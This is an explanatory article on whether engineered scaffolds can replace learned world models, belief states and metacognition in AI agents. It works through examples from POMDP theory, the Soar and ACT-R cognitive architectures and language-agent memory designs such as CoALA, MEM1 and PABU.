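# Can explicit scaffolding substitute for learned world models and metacognition in AI agents?

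## What would it mean for a scaffold to replace something a model learns?

An AI agent is a system that acts on its surroundings, observes what follows and uses the result to choose its next action. Most agents in 2026 are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text to take in text and produce text. The network cannot open a file, keep notes from one day to the next or run a test on its own, so engineers surround it with ordinary software that provides these abilities. An agent can gain an ability through training, which changes the network, or through structure that people build outside it. Researchers disagree about the extent to which such structure can replace training, especially for predicting how the agent's surroundings will respond to its actions and telling when its own answers are unreliable, two abilities that a capable agent seems to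 need.

### Models, scaffolds and agents

In machine learning, a *model* is a learned function that takes context as input and returns an output. For example, it might take a request to translate a sentence and return the translation. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single call like this as the simplest case of an agent. What the model has learned is stored in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while the agent works.

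The *scaffold* is everything around the model that makes it an agent: prompts, tools, memory and the control code that calls the model repeatedly. In a coding assistant, for instance, the scaffold passes the model a bug report, runs the commands the model writes, returns the error messages and stops when the tests pass. Many engineers call the scaffold a "harness". Some authors use "scaffold" for what they assemble before a run and "harness" for the software that executes it, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the software keeps rebuilding the prompt and the tools during the run, so the two overlap. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

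The scaffold affects how capable an agent appears. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes SWE-agent, which gave a model special commands for searching, editing and testing code and had a reported success rate of 12.5% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. That figure is long out of date, but the inference from it still holds. If redesigning the commands changes what the same class of model can do, a benchmark score can't be credited to the weights alone.

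At the other extreme, an *end-to-end learned agent* uses only trained weights to track its situation, plan and choose actions. One example is a network that takes in the pixels of a video game and outputs joystick moves, with no hand-written planner in between.

A *world model* is anything that predicts what happens when an agent takes an action in a given state. Three lines of code that predict a cup will fall when the gripper opens are a very small world model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines the term broadly, as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with prediction or decisions. The word "learned" excludes hand-written simulators, which should also count because they can make the same predictions. Zhu also distinguishes a world model from a *policy*, which picks actions, but acknowledges that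 a good policy may contain much world knowledge without producing a prediction that anyone can read.

### Acting without seeing everything

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the standard account of action under incomplete information. It begins with a robot in an office building where the corridors look so similar that its sensors cannot determine which floor it is on. This is an example of *partial observability*, which means that an agent's observations do not reveal the whole state of its environment. The robot's best summary of its position is a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, given everything the robot has observed and done so far.

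In their small worked example, a robot moves along a row of four squares, with the goal on square three. The robot can tell only whether it is on the goal. A step east succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes west. At the start, the robot is equally likely to be on square one, two or four. After it steps east and does not find the goal, the probabilities for those squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second step east without finding the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Every square the robot has seen looked the same, yet it now has a fair idea of where it is, because it could use its world model (here, the odds that a step succeeds) to treat its own movements as evidence. The example also separates the world model, which describes how things change, from the belief state, which describes how things probably are now, two things that people often confuse.

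A properly computed belief state contains all the information from the agent's past that bears on the present state of the world. Kaelbling and colleagues could therefore split the agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which uses the belief to choose an action. An engineer can make the same split by writing the estimator as code and using a network as the policy.

### A key and two rooms

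Suppose a key is equally likely to be in room A or room B. Each time an agent looks, it loses 1 point and gets a reading that is correct 80% of the time, with errors independent across looks. Opening the right door gains 10 points, opening the wrong one loses 10, and either ends the game. An agent that opens a door without looking has an expected score of 0.

Now it looks and reads "A". Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, weighs each room by its earlier probability and by how likely that room made the reading:

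P(A, given "A") = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.80

Opening door A now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. A reading of "B" would have given door B the same value, so looking once and then opening a door has an expected value of 5, after subtracting 1 for the look, compared with 0 for a blind guess.

If the agent looks again and reads "A" a second time, the 0.80 serves as the new starting point:

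P(A, given "A" twice) = (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94

If the agent reads "A" a second time, opening door A is worth about 8.8. That reading has probability 0.68. With probability 0.32 the agent reads "B", its belief drops back to 0.50, and opening either door is worth 0. The average is 0.68 × 8.82 + 0.32 × 0 = 6, the same as before the second look. Looking also takes 1 off the payoff, so looking once more and then opening a door is worth 5, compared with 6 for opening at once.

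The reason is that information is worth nothing if it will not change the decision, a general point made in Stanford University's teaching slide *Value-of-Information*. When the first reading is "A", a second reading cannot make door B the better choice. If the second is also "A", the agent opens door A, and if it is "B", the two doors are equally good.

The words "followed by opening a door" matter here because one extra reading cannot overturn the agent's choice, but several can. If the agent keeps looking until one room is two readings ahead, it needs about 2.9 looks on average and nets 5.88 from the start, compared with 5 for a single look. *Selecting Computations* (2012) explains that rules that consider at most one more step tend to stop too early, because changing one's mind often takes more than one step. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) accordingly distinguishes the "myopic"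 value of a step, which assumes the agent stops right after it, from the "dynamic" value, which counts the later steps it opens up. Anyone who writes a stopping rule into a scaffold has to choose between the two, and in this toy game choosing the myopic value reduces the winnings by 15%.

### Doubt about the world and doubt about one's own reasoning

The 0.80 is a measure of the agent's uncertainty about the key, but an agent may also have reason to doubt its own working. A language model that does the update in prose might count the first reading twice and arrive at 0.94. It would need to redo the calculation to fix that error, not look at the room again. Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, make a similar distinction in brains between first-order representations, which are about the world, and higher-order ones, which are about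 the first-order representations and how noisy or reliable they are.

*Metacognition* is monitoring one's own thinking and using the result to control what one does next. The psychologists Nelson and Narens described it in 1990 as a scheme with two levels, which *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) restates for language models. The object level does the task, such as searching memory for a name, and the meta level keeps a model of that work. Monitoring carries information up to the meta level, such as how close the search is to finding the name, and control carries decisions back down, such as whether to keep searching or give up.

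Monitoring and control can occur separately, as *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) stresses. An agent that marks its sum as doubtful but opens the door anyway has monitoring without control. If it instead redoes every sum three times, whether easy or hard, it is controlling its work without monitoring it. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) argues that monitoring becomes useful only when something acts on it. Its scaffold prompts the model to estimate its chance of success before it tries, and uses such reports to manage further attempts.

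Checking one's work takes time, much as looking carries a penalty of 1 in the key-and-rooms example. *Learning to select computations* (2017) distinguishes reasoning, which asks what to do, from metareasoning, which asks how to decide what to do. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) extends the older theory of the value of outside information to information that an agent produces by thinking. The key-and-rooms arithmetic therefore applies to checking too, and redoing a sum is worthwhile if the expected gain from catching a mistake outweighs the time it takes.

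### Where each piece could live

Everything the agent needs for the key game can sit in trained weights or in a scaffold.

| Piece | In a learned policy | In a written scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| World model: a look is right 80% of the time | implicit in the weights | a number in a file |
| Belief state: 0.80 on room A | a pattern in the network's activations | a row in a table, which code updates by Bayes' rule |
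| Stopping rule | a trained tendency to open after enough agreement | "open when either room passes 0.9" |
| Check on the agent's own sums | a trained habit of going back over them | a second program that recomputes the table |

To get the learned version, an engineer would let a network play many thousands of games and reward it according to the payoff. The engineer would not need to give it the 80% figure or Bayes' rule. Researchers have run experiments to find out whether networks trained without such rules form anything like a belief state. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) set out to measure how much information the memory of a reward-trained network shares with the correct belief. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) examined 45 small networks of the type that underlies language models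 and found a direction in their activations along which evidence about a hidden cause moves the internal state, a candidate "belief coordinate". The match was rougher in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), which used more natural text. A linear readout from the best layer of a language model accounted for about half the variation in an ideal observer's beliefs (R² of 0.49) and picked the true hidden state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that, in all work of this kind, a network does not necessarily use a belief that researchers can decode from it.

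*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) tests the written version on the Tiger problem, which closely resembles the key game. A tiger waits behind one of two doors. Listening loses 1 point and is right 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. *Convex Is Back* (2025) describes the best policy as listening until the belief passes a threshold and then opening a door. The large penalty makes this threshold high. After one reading, opening a door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average, so the agent should listen again. In one agent, code outside the language model GPT-4o updated the belief by Bayes' rule and gave the model only the resulting probabilities, without a threshold. This agent opened the right door in 38 of 40 games. GPT-4o opened the right door in 32 games when it had only the latest reading, and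 in 32 when it kept belief notes in its own words. In both of these setups, it opened a door on the first turn of every game.

This result is only suggestive. When Chattopadhayay and Halder reran the same set-up as the baseline for another comparison, it succeeded in 21 of 25 games (84%), hardly above the 80% of its rivals. They also did not test the most obvious alternative, which is to give the same model the full list of past readings in its prompt. So the test shows only that GPT-4o did better in one run with the table than with a single reading or its own loose notes, not that it needed the table.

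### Three things "substitute" can mean

The claim that a scaffold can substitute for a learned ability may mean that an agent with the scaffold performs as well as one that has learned the ability. In the key game, that means netting about 5.88 per game. The score alone is enough to test this, regardless of how the agent works internally.

Replacement may instead mean that the information the agent needs is stored outside the weights. One can test this by erasing the belief table or putting false numbers in it. If the agent still wins as often, it was getting its beliefs from somewhere else. van Duijn and colleagues connect this sense of replacement to an argument from philosophy that a notebook can serve as memory if its owner reliably consults it. By the same reasoning, if the agent reliably consults a map or simulator in the scaffold, the whole system has a world model, even if the language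 model inside lacks one.

The third claim is that the scaffold reaches the same result with fewer resources or in a way that is easier to check. A written table's clearest advantage is that it is easier to check. A person who knows nothing about neural networks can read it, and if a better sensor raises the 80% to 90%, someone changes one number instead of retraining a network. It is less clear that the scaffold takes fewer resources. The belief-table agent in the Tiger test used 1,270 tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) per game, against 459 for the agent with only the latest reading. More important, somebody had to know the rules. Chattopadhayay and Halder supplied their engine with the exact odds and concede that its theoretical guarantees no longer hold if those odds are wrong. Few real tasks come with known odds, so people or a training process must find them first.

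One of the three claims can be true of a scaffold while another is false. A scaffold with the short-sighted stopping rule holds all the right information outside the weights but still scores lower than a well-trained network. Another scaffold might match the network's score at three times the price, and an operator who has to answer for the agent's decisions might gladly pay it.

Working agents nearly always mix scaffolding and learning. The Tiger agent kept its beliefs in code, while its model's weights determined when it stopped listening. LessWrong's *Language model cognitive architecture* describes the language model in such systems as a "cognitive engine", with other components filling the gaps in its abilities, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes agency to the coupling of the model and its surroundings. Even for an end-to-end network, a person specifies the possible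 actions and the reward. Scaffolds therefore replace learning to different degrees, and the degree may differ for the world model, the belief state and the stopping rule of the same agent. Soar and ACT-R, two architectures that fix an agent's memories and processes in advance, are much closer to full scaffolding than to full learning.

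## How do Soar and ACT-R hold beliefs, plans and uncertainty?

Soar and ACT-R are *cognitive architectures*, fixed designs that are each meant to support all of an agent's thinking. Soar has been in development since the early 1980s, mainly for building AI agents that can handle many kinds of task. ACT-R, short for Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational, is mainly used to model people, including how long they take and what they get wrong. Neither does anything useful when first installed. According to the Soar manual, Soar cannot solve any problem until someone adds knowledge of how to act. This knowledge consists of if-then rules, which fill the role of trained weights in a language-model agent.

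*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) finds that the two architectures have much the same structure. *Working memory* holds the current situation, the agent's goals and whatever it has just recalled. *Procedural memory* holds skills, as rules that test working memory and change it. *Declarative memory* holds facts and experiences, which have no effect until a rule requests them and they enter working memory. On each cycle, the architecture selects one action, which changes working memory for the next cycle. In models of people, a cycle represents about 50 milliseconds. Neither architecture has a special module for planning or language, so longer reasoning has to be built from many cycles.

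A belief in working memory is normally a short symbolic statement, such as "block B is on the table", with no probability attached. The robot in Kaelbling and colleagues' example, which was 74% sure that it was on square four, would have to store "I am on square four" without the 74%, unless a programmer wrote rules to keep the probabilities as ordinary numbers and update them.

### One decision in Soar

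In Soar, any action, mental or physical, is called an *operator*. Separate rules propose operators, evaluate them and apply the selected one (Laird, 2022, *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*). Rules fire in parallel whenever they match working memory, but Soar selects only one operator at a time.

The manual's running example has three blocks, A, B and C, side by side on a table. The goal is to stack them with A on top, B in the middle and C at the bottom. Any block can go on either of the others, so the proposal rules generate six moves. Evaluation rules can then add *preferences*, such as "this move is better than that one" or "reject this move". In the manual's program, none of the six moves is preferred to the others, and Soar may pick one at random.

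If the programmer does not allow a random pick, Soar has six candidates and no grounds for choosing, which is an *impasse*. It then creates a *substate*, a separate workspace that records why the choice failed and links back to the original situation. If the programmer has supplied rules for looking ahead, Soar uses them to copy the positions of the blocks, try each move on a copy and count how many moves would remain. Putting B on C leaves one more move. Putting B on A leaves two, because B has to move again. Each of the other four leaves three, because a block must go back to the table before Soar can start the tower.

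A rule in the substate then creates the preference "B onto C is best". This settles the original choice, so Soar selects the move and deletes the substate with all its copies. Application rules update working memory to record that B is on C and no longer on the table, and that C is no longer clear.

Rules of this last kind are also the agent's world model, because the look-ahead uses them to predict how each move would change a copy of the state. They are short and anyone can read them, but their accuracy depends on the person who wrote them. If the real gripper drops one block in ten, the rules, and therefore the look-ahead, still predict success every time.

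Soar also forms plans through impasses. A household robot might select an abstract operator such as "fetch" but have no rules for applying it directly. This causes an impasse, which opens a substate where the robot can select "find object" and "go to object", and these may open substates of their own. Laird stresses that the agent generates the plan from its knowledge at the time rather than following a fixed list of steps. The plan can disappear at once if the world changes. If a person takes away every block but one while the agent is deliberating, only one proposal remains and the impasse ends.

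### What Soar keeps from its deliberation

Soar saves the result of the look-ahead as a new rule through *chunking*. It traces back from the new preference to the facts in the original situation that the reasoning depended on, and makes them the rule's conditions. In the blocks example, the rule would be roughly "if the goal is the tower A-B-C, all three blocks are clear, C is on the table and moving B onto C is a proposed move, then that move is best." When the same situation comes up again, the rule fires alongside the other evaluation rules, so no impasse occurs and Soar does not need to simulate the six possible futures again.

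A rule created by chunking is only as correct as the reasoning that produced it. If the application rules wrongly assume a perfect gripper, chunking preserves that assumption and removes the deliberation that might have exposed it. Chunking also requires that the same reasoning always give the same result, so Soar does not use it when numeric preferences decided the outcome. Choices based on estimated probabilities therefore stay slow or depend on another mechanism.

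Some of Soar's evaluation rules carry a number for the expected future reward of an operator, which Soar adjusts after each outcome through reinforcement learning. Soar uses these numbers only when its other preferences don't determine a choice, so a hand-written rule against collisions always outranks a learned preference for speed. Laird also describes an agent for Liar's Dice, a game of bidding on hidden dice, that combined reinforcement learning with simple models of its opponents.

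Soar relies on memory for things the agent cannot currently see. It stores a snapshot of its situation after every decision, and a robot can search these snapshots for the place where it last saw an object. In one tabletop system, the robot's arm blocked the camera's view of a red block, and the agent used its knowledge of space and of how objects persist to keep the block in working memory. Memory handles partial observability only up to a point, because the agent remembers that the block is there but does not estimate the probability that somebody has moved it.

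### Memory and choice in ACT-R

ACT-R has a much smaller working memory than Soar. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues) describes separate modules for goals, memory, perception and movement, each of which places small records in a *buffer*. Rules, called *productions*, respond to patterns in these buffers. Each buffer holds one record at a time, so an ACT-R model constantly has to store intermediate results in declarative memory and retrieve them.

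Whether a fact comes back depends on its *activation*, a number that rises with use and falls with time. Taatgen, Lebiere and Anderson, in *Modeling paradigms in ACT-R*, give the basic part of it as

B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d)

where each t is the time since one past use and d is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. For a fact that the model used 1, 4 and 9 seconds ago,

B = ln(1 + 0.5 + 0.333) = ln(1.833) ≈ 0.61

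If 100 seconds pass without another use, the times become 101, 104 and 109 seconds, and

B = ln(0.0995 + 0.0981 + 0.0958) = ln(0.293) ≈ −1.23

The formula comes from a study of how often things recur in people's surroundings. Activation is meant to estimate the logarithm of the odds that the model will need the fact. If we take that estimate literally, the probability has dropped from 65% (odds of 1.83 to 1) to 23% (odds of 0.29 to 1).

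ACT-R then adds a bonus for relevance to the current goal and some random noise, and retrieves the most active matching fact if it clears a threshold. For a single candidate with activation A, threshold τ and noise setting s, the probability of retrieval is

P = e^(A/s) / (e^(τ/s) + e^(A/s))

With the usual s of 0.25, a threshold of 0 and no bonus, ACT-R has a 92% chance of retrieving the example fact at first and a less than 1% chance after the delay. Retrieval time is proportional to e^(−A), so a successful retrieval after the delay takes about six times as long. Psychologists can compare both predictions with people's errors and response times.

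However, activation reflects uncertainty about whether a fact will be useful, not whether it is true, so a false fact that the model has rehearsed often will be very active. Taatgen and colleagues accept this, saying that truth is not a basic notion in ACT-R because useful knowledge is usually true.

Their sugar-factory example shows how far such a memory can substitute for a world model. Each day a player chooses a workforce, and the factory's output is twice the workforce minus the previous day's output, with a random variation of up to one ton either way. The target is 9 tons. The ACT-R model isn't given this formula and only stores past days. If yesterday's output was 7, it searches for a day when output went from 7 to 9, and may find one when it went from 6 to 9 with a workforce of 8. It copies the 8, which is also what the formula recommends. The model hit the target 9 times in its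 first 40 trials and 14 times in the next 40, compared with 8 and 15 for human players, who could not explain the formula afterwards either. The model needs no description of how the factory works, but it can't predict what a workforce of 8 would do in a situation unlike any it has stored.

ACT-R chooses between productions by their *utility*, a running estimate of how well each has paid off. As Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*, explain, a reward updates the utility of the productions that led to it, and a reward that arrives late counts for less. The standard rule is

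new U = old U + α × (R − delay − old U)

Stocco and colleagues print the utility update equation with the sign of the correction reversed, which would push utility away from the reward. If a production has a utility of 5, the learning rate α is 0.2 and a reward of 10 arrives after 2 seconds, the delay reduces the reward to 8, and the utility moves a fifth of the way from 5 to 8, to 5.6. Because of noise, the model occasionally selects productions with lower utility, so it keeps trying alternatives.

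Older versions of ACT-R calculated a production's utility with a different formula, U = PG − C, as *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R* (2014) recounts. P is the production's estimated chance of reaching the goal, G is the value of the goal and C is the cost. P was a record of confidence, based on a tally of successes and failures. The newer utility combines the chance of success, payoff and delay into one number, so nobody can recover the chance of success from it.

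### The wall

Laird describes a "wall" in both Soar and ACT-R between the data that the agent reasons with and the *metadata* that the architecture keeps about those data. The metadata include activation and utility, which determine what the agent remembers and does. No rule can test or set these values, although an engineer can stop an ACT-R model and read them all.

The agent gets only indirect hints of a fact's activation, such as a retrieval that fails or takes a long time, though it can raise the activation by rehearsing the fact. After the fall from 0.61 to −1.23 in the worked example, the rules would receive a slow answer or, far more often, no answer. So even in systems built almost entirely from readable parts, part of the uncertainty is explicit to the engineer but not to the agent. A scaffold that logs a confidence score but never shows it to the model would have the same gap.

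Laird suggests that the memory buffer could show the activation of whatever it has just retrieved, as a rough sign of confidence that rules could read but not change. The agent would then have to learn, or be told, what the number means. Since activation depends on how a fact has been used and not on whether it is true, a high value would mean only that the fact was easy to retrieve.

Soar's rules do get one signal that ACT-R's lack, an impasse, which shows that a choice has failed and why. This makes planning and other reasoning about the agent's own decisions easier to build in Soar, and Laird calls metacognition "relatively unexplored" in ACT-R. However, an impasse detects only missing or conflicting knowledge, not errors in that knowledge. If a faulty rule ranked "A onto B" as the best opening move in the blocks task, Soar would make the move without an impasse.

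### Metacognition with or without a separate monitor

The builders of ACT-R, Soar and a third architecture, Sigma, described the design their systems share in the Common Model of Cognition, a consensus account of what a human-like mind needs. The model originally covered only routine thought. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) describes what such an agent would need to reason about itself.

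Two other architectures, MIDCA and Clarion, add modules above ordinary cognition to monitor it, reason about it and change its course. This arrangement resembles the two levels that Nelson and Narens described. Because the modules run alongside ordinary cognition, they can access the history of the agent's processing and the rules that drive it.

Laird and colleagues want a single set of machinery instead. In their proposal, a thought is metacognitive simply because it is about the agent. "The last retrieval failed" would sit in working memory next to "block B is on the table", and the same rules, memories and learning processes would deal with both. They argue that this needs three additions:

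- *Process-state buffers*, in which every module reports how its work is going. A report might include success or failure, confidence, part of an answer, or a sense that an answer exists but will not come.
- *Episodic memory*, so that the agent can replay its earlier reasoning and look for the point where it went wrong.
- *Hypothetical states*, on which the agent's ordinary rules can work, with some mark to stop it from confusing them with reality.

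Existing architectures already have parts of this:

| | Soar | Sigma | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal that no action could be chosen | yes, a substate | yes, a substate | no |
| Separate episodic memory | yes | no | no |
| Built-in hypothetical states | yes, in substates | yes, in substates | no, programmers use conventions |

One of their examples is an agent playing Wordle. It retrieves "tripe", and the buffer shows that the word is rare. The agent can't recall an earlier game with that answer, but the buffer shows that the word is very familiar. A rare word that is very familiar is probably an old answer, so the agent drops it. The agent couldn't make this inference with the wall fully in place, because it has to read familiarity directly. In another example, a robot replays a chore, notices that it closed the refrigerator door only to open it again for the next item, and learns to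 leave it open.

Laird and colleagues acknowledge that the unified design has drawbacks. The agent can examine only what reaches working memory, so it cannot inspect its long-term memories as a whole. It also has to interrupt a task to reason about it, and a missing or incorrect rule may cause errors in both the task and the agent's check of it. A separate monitor avoids the interruption, but somebody must supply it with its own knowledge. Laird and colleagues illustrate the two designs with examples but do not test them against each other, so which one catches more mistakes remains an open question.

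### What hand-written knowledge achieved

These systems have been used for much more than toy problems such as stacking blocks. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, surveyed 84 architectures and found more than 900 practical projects. Stocco and colleagues count about 1,000 scientific publications on ACT-R. The largest Soar agent, TacAir-Soar, used more than 8,000 rules to play military pilots in large training simulations. It flew every kind of US tactical mission for fixed-wing aircraft and talked to other participants in standard military language. Soar has controlled more than 20 real robots, and some Soar agents have run continuously for 30 days.

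Rosie, a Soar agent that learns from instructions in restricted English, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles. A teacher explains the goal, the legal moves and words such as "captured", and Rosie can generalise from a single lesson. This shows the strength of explicit knowledge, because a learned policy would usually need many games to learn what Rosie learns from a few sentences.

Laird lists 15 capabilities that he thinks a human-like agent needs. He gives Soar full credit for eight, partial credit for five and none for two, which are a sense of self and common-sense knowledge. He adds that a harsher judge would give only partial credit for many of the eight, because showing a capability in a few tasks does not show that it works in all of them. Metacognition gets partial credit because impasses help an agent reason about its actions but don't automatically help it reason about what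 it knows.

Acquiring knowledge is a deeper problem. Rosie does not get very far without a person to guide it, and it cannot form new abstract concepts on its own. Soar also has no built-in way to learn what its actions will do, though in one project, begun in 2020, agents build such predictions from remembered events. Kotseruba and Tsotsos note that symbolic systems excel at planning and reasoning but cope less well with raw perception and changing surroundings, where it is hard to write rules for what matters. Laird leaves open whether Soar lacks common sense only because nobody has entered the knowledge, which entering more would fix, or because its memories could not represent and use that knowledge properly anyway.

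### Language models as authors and advisers

Large language models offer a new source of this knowledge. *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng et al., 2025) tested whether models could write Soar rules for 100 water-jug puzzles, such as measuring out 1 litre with a 3-litre and a 5-litre jug. Given only a puzzle's description, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max produced no working rule sets. With one example to copy from, they succeeded on 55% and 66% of the puzzles, respectively.

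Yuan and colleagues then built a loop in which one language model writes the rules, Soar runs them, and a second model reads the record of the run and suggests repairs. Both models can look up Soar's syntax and earlier successes. With this loop, a smaller Gemini model reached 86% and a Qwen model 91%. Running the rules and reading the errors seems to have mattered most, because removing the second model lowered the score by 23 percentage points, compared with 17 for the syntax reference and 14 for the earlier successes.

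Yuan and colleagues' claims about efficiency need more care, because the thousandfold gain is over a very weak baseline. The generated rules took about 14 to 16 decision cycles on average, compared with an optimum of 8 and about 27,000 for the hand-written rules. But the hand-written rules were deliberately basic, and an agent using them seems to have wandered among legal moves until it happened to reach the answer. The examples on Soar's own website include look-ahead search for these puzzles, and Yuan and colleagues put them in the models' reference library but did not run them as a baseline. The hand-written rules were also more reliable when there was enough time to wander. They solved every easy puzzle and every three-jug variant, while the generated rules solved 96% and 80–90%. The generated rules did better on the hard puzzles, solving 77% and 87% against 47%.

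Yuan and colleagues also conclude that good structure can matter more than model size, because the small Gemini model in the loop beat the larger one without it. But the small model got repeated attempts with feedback, while the larger one got a single example. The result does show that a weaker model with a test environment can beat a stronger model without one, at least among models from early 2025.

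In *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT translate a simple counting program between the two architectures, six times in each direction. Syntax errors appeared in 67% of the first drafts from ACT-R to Soar and 72% of those from Soar to ACT-R, but all 12 programs worked after a few rounds of expert correction. Soar handles impasses and subgoals automatically, so translations into ACT-R needed extra productions to handle them. Counting is a very easy task, and the versions of ChatGPT used (3.5 and 4o) were already old, so the study is better evidence of how the architectures differ than of what language models can now do.

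In both projects, the rules came from what a language model had learned instead of from a human author, but people could still read and run them, and Soar or ACT-R still made the decisions. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) proposes keeping the language model available during the work as well. In its design for a kitchen robot, a Soar agent is in charge. The agent uses a language model to translate free-form speech and supply common sense, because Soar agents lack both abilities. It checks each reply against its knowledge of the kitchen and can ask the person when it is unsure. So far, Lindes and Skiker have tested only separate pieces of the language problem with ChatGPT, and it is unclear how often a Soar agent would have enough knowledge to catch a plausible mistake by the language model.

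Agents controlled by a language model also borrow ideas from cognitive architectures. CoALA, a framework for such agents, borrows the division of memory into working, procedural and declarative. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) uses activation to decide which stored notes a language model should see. Its simplified formula requires only the number of successful uses and the time since a qualifying use, whereas ACT-R's requires the time of every use. For the fact in the worked example, timed from the latest use and with no bonus for importance, the simplified formula gives about 1.04 at first and −0.93 after 100 seconds, a fall of 1.97 compared with ACT-R's 1.83. The full score adds terms for relevance, how well the source has been verified, and contradictions with other notes. The last two add evidence about whether a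 note is true, which ACT-R's activation does not include.

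## How can a language-model agent keep its beliefs and uncertainty outside the model?

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to put whatever the agent should remember back into the prompt. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, modelled the organisation of this memory on Soar. In their framework, CoALA, working memory is a set of ordinary program variables. Code builds each prompt from some of these variables, sends it to the model and parses the reply back into them.

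CoALA has the same three kinds of long-term memory as Soar: episodic, semantic (for facts) and procedural. Procedural memory holds the agent's skills, partly in its code and partly in the model's weights. Sumers and colleagues compare the weights to a huge set of production rules with probabilities attached. People can read the code but not the weights. However, code handles only the situations its author anticipated, so Sumers and colleagues advise using it sparingly, for general procedures such as search.

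The decision cycle of proposing, evaluating, selecting and executing actions also follows Soar's. Some actions affect the outside world, such as clicking a link, while others retrieve a memory, reason about the contents of working memory or store something for later.

Early language agents used only parts of this cycle. In ReAct (2022), the model writes a thought and then an action, the scaffold adds the action's result to the prompt, and the loop repeats. ReAct never compares alternative actions, and its growing prompt is its only memory. Reflexion (2023) has the model reflect on a failed attempt and saves the lesson, such as "there is no dishwasher in kitchen", for the next attempt. Planner-executor loops separate choosing the steps from carrying them out. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) describes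 an elaborate example, the Modular Agentic Planner, in which separate modules break the task down, propose actions, check for errors, predict the next state, evaluate that state and coordinate the other modules.

CoALA gives an agent somewhere to store every belief but doesn't specify how to record its uncertainty. Reflexion's note about the dishwasher, much like "block B is on the table" in Soar, is an assertion with no level of confidence attached, even if the agent looked in only half the kitchen.

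### Four ways to carry the past

Take the key game again, in which each look is right 80% of the time. Suppose the agent has looked three times and read "A", "A" and "B". The "B" cancels one "A", so the correct probability for room A is 0.80. The agent could carry this experience forward in four forms:

| Form | Record after three looks | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw history | Look 1: A. Look 2: A. Look 3: B. | Nothing, but the model must work out the odds again at every step |
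| Prose summary | The key seems to be in room A. | The number of readings, and the fact that one disagreed |
| Labelled claims | Key in room A: probable. Key in room B: unlikely. | The exact odds, and any guarantee that the claims fit together |
| Probability distribution | A: 0.80, B: 0.20 | Where the evidence came from, and any possibility outside the two rooms |

Many agents use the raw history. As *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) explains, the model has to infer the state of the world from the whole transcript each time it acts. But keeping the history lets the agent reconsider old evidence. If it learns that the sensor was faulty on the first look, it can drop that reading and return to 50:50. An agent that kept only the 0.80 would have no record of which reading to remove.

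The transcript also keeps growing. Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) point out in *MEM1* that this requires more computation, pushes the input beyond the lengths the model was trained on and surrounds the useful facts with irrelevant text. Chattopadhayay and Halder add that a language model may respond differently to the same evidence when it is written differently, as with "A, A, B" and "B, A, A", which justify the same belief.

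MEM1 replaces the transcript with a prose summary. At each turn, the model writes a new block of text that combines memory with reasoning, and the scaffold deletes the older material. Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for completing the task but not for saving memory. Since the old text was gone, the model could earn the reward only by carrying the right facts forward. It was trained on pairs of questions, but on sets of 16 it scored 3.5 times as high as a general-purpose model twice its size and used less than a third as much memory. The larger model had not had this training, so the summary can't account for the whole difference.

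*ABBEL* (2025) uses two model calls per step. The model chooses an action from its written belief alone, then rewrites the belief after seeing the result.

Summaries tend to omit uncertainty. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticises existing memory systems for turning partial evidence into settled conclusions. For example, if two of three readings place a key in room A and the agent replaces all three with "the key is in room A", it can no longer tell how much weight a new reading of "B" deserves. The model could write "probably in A, though one of three readings disagreed", but an ordinary summary prompt doesn't require it.

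*PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a more structured record. It contains the user's request, the current stage of the task, the actions tried at this stage, the actions available and any observations the model has selected to save. If an action doesn't complete the stage, it goes on the list of tried actions so that the agent doesn't keep repeating it. Jiang and colleagues call this record a belief state but acknowledge that it doesn't estimate probabilities.

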